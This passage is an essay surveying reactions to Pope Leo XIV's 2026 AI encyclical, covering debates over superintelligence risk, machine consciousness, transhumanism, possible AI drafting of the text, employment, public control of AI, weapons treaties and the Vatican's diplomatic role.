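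Commentators offered two explanations for Leo's omission. One of the people Mowshowitz quoted thought many of the drafters were "kindly but cloistered Catholic bureaucrats" who were unlikely to believe in AGI, and Dean Ball agreed. Carlo Martinucci, a Catholic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, thought readers had mistaken the text's subject, which he saw as Catholic social doctrine in a time shaped by AI rather than AI itself.

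Nathan Schneider thought the choice was deliberate. In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* (2026), he summarised his argument that Leo had set out to counter the "secular apocalypses" that have spread through AI culture. In her report for The Verge, *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, Field also thought Leo had good reasons not to mention superintelligence. The bluntest defence of his priorities came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* complained that policymakers "obsessing over science fiction" were ignoring slower harms already happening.

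This last argument is weaker than it seems, because a government that can inspect AI systems, hold companies responsible and slow a release has tools against both kinds of danger. Leo asked for all three. Calling a danger science fiction is also not evidence of how likely it is. Leo was more careful than some of his defenders, leaving extinction out without calling it a fantasy.

Leo has since moved a little closer to the safety community's concern. On 30 October 2026 he told a group at the Vatican that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) gives the central points of the speech. At a small private meeting just beforehand, the group had heard from Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, and had discussed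 what a commission might recommend. The meeting was a little like the consultation John-Clark Levin wanted, although Marcus does not connect it with him.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large claims about AI, fits Häggström's theory poorly because he doubts that today's machines have minds but still worries about where AI is heading. He fully endorsed Leo's points, including the repeated claim that AI feels nothing, and also agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is "untenable".

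### Living beside smarter machines

Dean Ball called the encyclical's "axiomatic denial of AI cognition" a "punt of the highest order", meaning that Leo had put off the hardest question. When people thought he was asking the Church to say that AI has a soul or feelings, he said he wasn't. He wanted the Church to consider what human beings should do "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet".

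One reader replied that this was "like criticizing the pope for being catholic". The reply has some force against Ball's remark about cognition, because a pope was never going to define the mind as information processing. Mowshowitz partly accepted the point but answered that a pope can change what being Catholic means. Another commenter noted that Leo's position is far from the most dismissive a Catholic could take, since he accepts that AI is highly capable. The joke doesn't answer Ball's main question, because a Catholic can believe that only human beings have souls and still wonder how to live among machines that reason better than people do.

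Leo partly answered this in his second chapter, where he wrote that every person has the same dignity, that nobody has to earn it, and that people who produce more are not worth more. If dignity does not depend on intelligence, a more intelligent machine cannot take it away. In Catholic teaching, a newborn and a dying patient have full dignity, even though many animals and some software can outperform them at particular tasks.

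This is the best reply to Ball in the encyclical, but it is incomplete. It explains what people would keep, but not whether a doctor should overrule a machine that diagnoses better than she does, or what children should still learn from their parents' point of view. Leo did insist that any decision to kill must be made by a human being, and his reason, that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation, would still hold if the machines became much better. He offered much less guidance on the many ordinary decisions in which nobody dies and the machine is usually right.

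Yuval Levin wanted Leo to draw more on the Bible. He found it "frankly staggering" that profit was the only idol Leo saw in an age full of them. He wrote that large language models partly undo the confusion of languages at Babel by letting people direct computers in ordinary speech, and that this tempts people to wonder whether they could build something as great as themselves, or a kind of god. He quoted Psalm 115, in which those who make idols become like them. In Levin's view, an idol offers the rewards of a good life without the work that forms a person, and AI can do the same for a student who wants an essay without having to think it through.

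He was also more forgiving than most critics about Leo's uncertainty. Leo XIII wrote near the end of the nineteenth century, when the effects of industrial capitalism were clear, while Leo XIV had to write early in the AI era. That is a fair excuse for not knowing what AI is, but a poorer one for expressing so little doubt in paragraph 99.

### What Olah said, and what he did not

Christopher Olah leads the team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside AI models. At the launch on 25 May, with Leo in the room, Olah (2026) named three matters he wanted the Church's help with. The first two were how the gains from AI could reach the global poor and what human flourishing would look like once AI was everywhere. The third was the nature of the models. He said his team kept finding "evidence of introspection" and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and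 unease", but that he did not know what this meant.

The word "functionally" keeps this from flatly contradicting the pope. An internal state functionally mirrors fear if it plays some of the role that fear plays in a person, for example if a threat triggers it and it then makes the model more cautious. Leo denied that AI feels, but a scientist can look for such a state without knowing whether the model feels anything. Olah's findings more directly challenge Leo's other claim, that AI merely imitates, because a state that helps cause a model's behaviour involves more than choosing sad words when the conversation is sad.

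Häggström and Mowshowitz both thought Olah was disagreeing with paragraph 99 as politely as he could, and they seem to have been right. According to Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*, The New York Times reported in September that Olah was so troubled by the encyclical's position on machine consciousness that he suggested withdrawing Anthropic from the launch. According to the same report, he and his team then privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously.

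Christopher Hale, who writes the newsletter Letters from Leo, thought this showed how little Silicon Valley understands the Church. No laboratory or billionaire "gets to edit its doctrine", he wrote in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026). But Leo had signed the encyclical on 15 May, and Olah saw his advance copy only days before the launch, so Olah probably could not have edited anything. Catholic philosophers also routinely ask a pope's advisers to keep a question open.

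David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina whom Hale also quoted, made a more serious complaint. Since the previous autumn, Anthropic had been holding private meetings with religious scholars about whether its Claude models could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Decosimo objected that the company was "wining & dining" the scholars while many of them were under nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people regard Claude, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how fairly it presented the issue.

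Leo held to his position in his October speech, repeating the sentence about joy and pain and rejecting proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He argued on practical grounds that if the law treats a machine as a person, people may lose sight of human responsibility, and those the machine harms may be left facing "a faceless entity". This argument does not depend on paragraph 99. Someone who thinks Claude might feel something could still refuse to let a company blame Claude for the company's decisions, although they might also want rules against mistreating Claude.

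### Is the pope's view the AI ethicists' view?

Several critics thought they had heard Leo's argument before. One reader, Arthur B., had hoped for something in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas but found "Catholic-flavored Gebru". Timnit Gebru belongs to the AI ethics community, a group of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. Häggström also compared Leo's argument to those of Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. Ball saw the encyclical as the work of Western academia and campaigning organisations, which he said hold that AI "doesn't *really* think but it *is* racist".

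These critics compared Leo with the ethicists' established positions and quoted no response from Gebru or Bender to the encyclical. The obvious text for the comparison is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru and Bender wrote in 2021 with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They also warned about the environmental costs of large models and the prejudices that models absorb from their training data. Leo's position does resemble theirs, since he raises both concerns and also says that AI does not understand its own output.

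But Leo reaches that conclusion differently. The 2021 argument is that a system that learns only from the form of language has no access to what the language is about. Leo bases his argument on persons, who have bodies and consciences and grow through love, mistakes and forgiveness. Häggström objects to Bender and Gebru that the human brain is also made of simple parts, but admits that this objection does not work against Leo, who can answer that human beings have immortal souls. Häggström thinks that answer is false but coherent.

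The history doesn't support the critics very well either. The journalist Matthew Yglesias pointed out that the Church was first to deny that machines really think, and that Western academia is "the derivative version". Nathan Beacom, who knows the Catholic intellectual world in Rome, said its thinkers work in a different tradition with different concerns. Ball still thought the wording showed heavy academic influence, which could be true even if the ideas came from elsewhere.

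Secular ethicists have shown that much of Leo's practical teaching does not need a religious basis. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that AI reflects human words and deeds, and that people who mistake the reflection for a mind come to think less of themselves. Leo fears the same thing. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* praised his defence of work, his call for clear liability and his concern for each person's inner freedom, but argued that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation. Anna Su, writing for the Social Science Research Council, read his call to "disarm AI" as a rejection of domination for geopolitical or commercial gain, which an atheist could also support.

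Brian Patrick Green, the Santa Clara ethicist who had asked for a new *Rerum novarum*, was more interested in whether anyone would listen. "There's an openness right now, which is unusual," he told Transformer in December 2025, referring to Silicon Valley's willingness to hear arguments for slowing down. He also expected some people there to attack the Vatican or try to subvert its message. Green was willing to consider a future in which most people have no work, so he does not fit the critics' picture of an ethicist who cares only about present harms.

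### Transhumanism

Leo also disagrees with Silicon Valley about what people should want to become. Transhumanists hope to use technology to enhance people beyond their present limits, and posthumanists imagine merging people with machines. Leo rejected both in the encyclical, arguing that if some people can be perfected, others will count as inferior, and that limits such as illness and old age often help people grow in compassion and wisdom. In his view, a person can become more than human only through God.

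Mowshowitz found this alarming and brought up "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps gifted people to make everyone equal. The comparison raises a real difficulty, because Leo approves of relieving suffering but gave no clear rule for telling treatment from enhancement, and a drug that slowed ageing might be both. Mowshowitz also thought it "pretty rich" for a pope who promises eternal life to say that being finite does not diminish us. That jibe is weaker than it sounds, since Christians regard eternal life as a gift and Leo was criticising the attempt to engineer it.

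Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* saw the same conflict beneath the friendly launch. It contrasted the Church's humanism, which values people as limited creatures, with a "Promethean" humanism that values striving to overcome those limits. Some Christians embrace both. In *A Rapid Acent to Superintelligence is Humanity's Safest Harbor* (2026), a Christian transhumanist blogger accepted Leo's warning about Babel and concluded that people should build superintelligence as fast as possible, comparing this to crossing a bed of hot coals. The comparison assumes safe ground on the other side, which the AI safety community doubts.

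Readers can easily overestimate how many AI workers Leo was arguing against. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, the Catholic bioethicist Charles Camosy (2026) acknowledged that transhumanism has some support in Silicon Valley but argued that many people at the AI laboratories share the Church's view of humanity. Camosy also appears in the Times report on Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars. This may mean that he knows the laboratories better than most theologians do, or that he has met mainly employees who like talking to theologians.

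### Did AI help write the encyclical?

Soon after publication, the writers Daniel Filan and Linch separately argued that large parts of *Magnifica Humanitas* were probably AI-generated. Linch named Anthropic's Claude as the AI model most likely to have been used. Häggström called the evidence "overwhelming". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of John-Clark Levin's *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* said only that partial use of a language model was plausible.

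A text can look machine-written for innocent reasons. The Vatican issues its major documents in several languages, and a translator who used AI could leave traces of its style throughout the English version without AI having shaped the argument. Balanced contrasts and lists were also common in papal prose long before chatbots existed. Comparing the English with the version the drafters worked in, and examining any surviving drafts, would help distinguish AI translation from AI authorship.

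If AI did write some of the text, that would be embarrassing for a pope who warned that ready-made answers can weaken creativity and judgment. But it would not make his arguments false, and he took responsibility for them when he signed. Häggström, who often consults AI in his own writing, was uneasy about an AI helping to write guidance on how humanity should deal with AI, because he thinks AI systems may have values that conflict with ours.

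## Jobs, regulation and the Vatican's role in governing AI

Leo judges AI by whether it serves the common good. Even if AI makes a country richer on average, the country fails that test if most people lose their work or if a few companies or officials decide how everyone else must live with the technology. His two main demands are therefore that employers and governments protect work and that the public control AI.

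### Why a payment can't replace a job

Leo argues that work is part of a full human life and not only a source of income. People use their abilities at work and find that others need them. A government payment can replace a lost wage, but not these other benefits of work. Leo therefore wants companies and states to protect employment before jobs disappear.

This seems to clash with his teaching that nobody has to earn their dignity. If a person who produces nothing is worth as much as anyone else, it is unclear what unemployment takes away. The best answer is that a laid-off worker keeps all of her worth but loses one of the main ways of expressing it.

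Some Catholics who work on AI had been preparing for a future with fewer jobs. In August 2025 Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist in Rome, told Religion News Service that people who lose their professions will ask what their purpose is, and that the Church can teach them their dignity lies "in being" rather than in output. Matthew Sanders of Longbeard saw a chance to rethink work as using one's gifts to serve others and God. The experts in the article agreed that the Church should start developing a theology of leisure. Brian Patrick Green wanted the Church to defend the workers AI harms most, which was closer to the position Leo later took.

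Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objected that if people had clung to their jobs in the past, we would still be ploughing by hand. He is right that farm machinery eliminated an enormous number of jobs that hardly anyone wants back. A law in 1900 that made farms keep all their labourers would have left everyone poorer. But Leo has said the Church does not oppose technological progress, and he can accept farm machinery while still asking what happened to the labourers it replaced. Leo XIII wrote *Rerum novarum* because the gains from industrialisation had reached many workers late or not at all.

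Scholl's comparison also assumes that new jobs will replace the old ones. That may be true for a while. Religion News Service cited a World Economic Forum projection that AI would replace 9 million jobs within five years and perhaps create 11 million. But the people who lose their jobs will often lack the skills for the new ones. Former farmhands could move to factories and offices because machines could not yet do that work, so the history of the plough is a poor guide if AI eventually does most office work too.

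Zvi Mowshowitz's objection, that redistributing money does less damage than protecting jobs, is harder to answer. Suppose a company pays a clerk $50,000 a year for work that software could do for $10,000. If the law makes the company keep her, the work costs society $40,000 a year more than it needs to. If the company buys the software instead, the government can tax away the $40,000 saving and give it to her. The company is no worse off, and she might well prefer the free time to the $10,000 a year she has lost.

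Leo can answer that she might not, because she has also lost her colleagues and a skill she spent years acquiring. I think a second reply, about power, is stronger. A clerk can join a union and strike, but someone who lives on a government payment depends on voters and AI companies continuing to agree to it. Governments also tend to redistribute money only within their own borders. If an American company's software replaces a clerk in Manila, the United States may tax the profits and send her nothing. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Leo raised the wider problem in August 2026, when he told Catholic legislators that AI could become a form of "economic colonialism" that widens the gap between rich and poor nations.

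Olle Häggström asked why society should be organised around wage labour at all. Catholic teaching has never limited work to paid jobs. John Paul II's 1981 encyclical *Laborem exercens* defined work as any human activity, manual or intellectual, which would cover raising children or tending a garden. This broad definition makes it harder for Leo to conclude that companies need to preserve employment, because a generous payment might free people to do more of this work. He also has to show that most people currently find such work mainly through a job. That is plausible for the next decade or so, but less obviously true of a society that has had time to develop alternatives.

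### "Disarming" AI

Leo's best-known phrase for his second demand is that people must "disarm" AI. He wants strict limits on AI in war, but the phrase covers more than weapons. Anna Su reads it as a rejection of using AI to dominate others for political or commercial gain, which fits what he has said since. In his August speech, he warned that algorithms were already creating "a subtle form of domination" over who gets seen and heard.

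He also said that disarming AI is not enough and that "we must build". According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*, he illustrated this at the May launch with the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he was a missionary at the time. He said rebuilding had meant repairing bonds and restoring trust as well as replacing what the water had destroyed.

In paragraph 107 of the encyclical, Leo turns this into a challenge to the AI companies. He writes that making AI more moral would not suffice "if that morality is determined by a few". PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* quoted the line. AI researchers call their central problem alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. In Leo's view, a company could solve this problem completely and the public would still have a grievance,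 because a few employees would have chosen the values.

The criticism applies to Anthropic, which writes the document that guides Claude's character. Christopher Olah welcomed outside checks at the launch, and the company has consulted outsiders, but it chooses whom to consult and what to do with the advice.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that state power over AI can turn into surveillance. This is a serious objection to public control, because a government that can inspect every powerful model and dictate its behaviour could use the same authority to watch its citizens or shape what chatbots tell them. But paragraph 107's objection to control by "a few" also applies to such a government, since ministers and their officials are few. Leo's principle requires courts and legislatures that can overrule whoever controls AI. Sacks's warning is a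 reason not to give that control to an unchecked ministry, but leaving it with unchecked companies doesn't remove the danger, because a company can hand its data to the state.

Mowshowitz feared that consultation would become obstruction. AI affects everyone, so if everyone it affects must have a say, any organised group can delay a useful product by claiming that it wasn't consulted. Housing and power line projects in rich countries already face this problem. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame who co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, defended broad consultation in National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?*, saying that everyone should have a chance to take part because everyone has a stake in AI. But a chance to take part need not be a veto. A regulator can hear objections for three months and then decide, which limits the delay. Mowshowitz has reason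 to doubt that regulators would keep to that deadline.

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, supported Leo. His support matters because he has warned for years about losing control of AI, a danger other safety researchers complained Leo had neglected.

### A binding treaty

No single country can control a technology that companies build and sell across borders, so the Vatican has looked to international law. Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty in December 2023, citing AI's global scale, according to CryptoSlate's *Pope Francis advocates for 'binding international treaty' on AI regulation*. Particle.news' *Pope Leo XIV Elevates Call for Binding AI Treaty at Vatican Summit* reported that by June 2025 some Church leaders wanted the treaty to create a superior authority that would oversee AI development and prevent a concentration of power. Leo's message to that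 month's conference in Rome proposed a way to judge AI and did not ask for a treaty, although the same summary had predicted that he would press for binding global rules.

Such an authority would give Sacks more reason to worry. It would need inspectors and the power to punish in order to restrain laboratories in both the United States and China, and citizens of either country would have trouble voting it out.

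A treaty limited to weapons has better prospects than a broader one. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) linked Leo's encyclical to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Leo had asked for clear responsibility at every stage, from those who design a military system to those who rely on it for a decision. Human Rights Watch counted 130 states in favour of a binding agreement to ban or regulate autonomous weapons, and governments were due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to consider opening negotiations. But the United States and Russia have long resisted such a treaty, which would be much less effective without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

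### Slowing down

In August 2025 neither Green nor Sanders wanted Leo to call for a slowdown, and Green asked for faster moral reflection instead. By September 2026 both had warmed to the idea. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, quoted Sanders calling the latest appeals for a slowdown "reasonable" and "overdue". Green, by then a member of the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, said that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should respect their judgment. The appeals now came from within the industry, including from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

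In the encyclical, Leo appealed several times to developers and politicians to slow down and reflect, PBS reported. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, pointed out that he had been talking about a pause long before the alarm of September. Slowing down to reflect is less demanding than a pause, for which governments would have to decide which systems must stop, for how long, and who checks.

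On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump, who had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax, told the UN General Assembly that he planned to encourage AI and "not rein it in". Six days later, on his flight home from France, Leo told reporters that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", which The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) described as an apparent rebuke of Trump. Leo said he was not panicking and could still sleep at night. But he wanted to make sure AI never reached a point "where it could destroy humanity", according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). Häggström had found this danger missing from the encyclical four months earlier.

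Winfield noted in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* how closely Leo was following the industry. Leo mentioned a report from that same afternoon about the chipmaker Nvidia introducing guardrails, and remarked that the company had previously resisted outside regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *'I don't think that that is fake news'* that Leo also questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

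Leo suggested that some people dismiss the danger because they gain from doing so, financially or otherwise. That is a fair suspicion of a company that sells AI chips. It is also a fair suspicion of those who support a common speed limit, since the limit could protect the leading laboratories from newer rivals, though neither side's motives show whether the danger is real.

The campaign group PauseAI responded to the encyclical in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* by asking readers to write to their representatives and sign a call to prohibit superintelligence. The group argues that governments will act only when inaction would lose them more votes than action. If so, a papal appeal matters mainly through its effect on how Catholics vote.

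### What the Vatican can do

The Vatican can't fine a company or inspect a data centre. Brookings' *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* said that Leo has a platform unlike any other leader's, because 1.4 billion Catholics and many others listen to him, but that his likely effect on governments and businesses is unclear. Catholics disagree with popes about many political questions, so the size of his audience is weak evidence of how many people he will persuade.

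The reception in Washington has been mixed. Vice President JD Vance called the encyclical "profound". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he had not known that "technology editorialising" was part of a pope's job, according to The National (2026). The newspaper said Trump's running quarrel with Leo might explain some of the conservative scepticism.

The Holy See is an observer at the United Nations and may speak but not vote. On 19 June 2026 its delegation welcomed the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Holy See Mission (2026) told the meeting that a rigorous assessment of AI's risks was "an act of responsibility" and no obstacle to progress. It also quoted Leo's view that ethical judgment must cover how engineers design a system as well as how people use it. In July Cardinal Parolin sent another message on Leo's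 behalf to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, introducing a video presentation of the encyclical (Holy See Press Office, *Introductory Message to the Video Presentation of the Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). These contributions are modest, but they put the Holy See behind a scientific body whose findings governments may find harder to dismiss than a pope's.

A more ambitious idea is that Leo could mediate between the United States and China. Supporters told National Catholic Register that he might lead a global summit, host talks between the two countries or have his diplomats work quietly. Green argued that the Church is suited to this because, unlike a national government, it has no investments in AI to protect. Will Jones runs the religions initiative at the Future of Life Institute, which works to prevent AI disasters. He pointed to the Vatican's past efforts against nuclear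 proliferation and human cloning.

The Vatican's record suggests when its mediation might work. John Paul II's envoys helped Argentina and Chile settle a border dispute that had brought them close to war in 1978, but both were Catholic countries that had agreed to let him mediate. Leo offered the Vatican as neutral ground for talks between Russia and Ukraine, but later said it lacked the leverage to bring them there. China looks more like the second case, because its government is reluctant to give up ground on AI and has clashed with the Holy See over who appoints bishops. "China is absolutely not willing," Green said, although he thought the United States would at least listen.

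Carozza called the chances of a meaningful international agreement "very poor". Victor Gaetan, who writes on Vatican diplomacy, saw no evidence that either country wanted to negotiate restraint and doubted that anything short of a disaster would change that. Charles Camosy replied that Cold War rivals had cooperated when survival was at stake, but their first major nuclear agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which rather supports Gaetan's view. The Vatican's most realistic role may be to keep channels open so that the two governments have somewhere to meet if a scare makes them want to negotiate.

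Leo also approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which joins several Vatican departments, on 12 May 2026, and the decision became public four days later (de Carvalho, 2026, *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*). According to Statement's *Pope creates Vatican commission on artificial intelligence*, the commission includes representatives of seven bodies, among them the doctrinal department and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. They are to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI, recommend policies for its use within the Holy See and encourage discussion of its ethics.

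On the September flight, Leo said the commission had started as a way to coordinate Vatican City's own use of AI. Since the encyclical appeared, people from many fields had contacted the Vatican about AI. The commission could therefore become a meeting place for scientists and officials, though it has no authority over them.

The Church has more practical leverage as a customer, through its more than 200,000 schools. Bishops and religious orders run most of them, so Leo could not simply set a purchasing policy from Rome. But if the bishops agreed to refuse any classroom chatbot that poses as a child's friend, companies that wanted to sell to Catholic schools would have to change their products, even without a new law.
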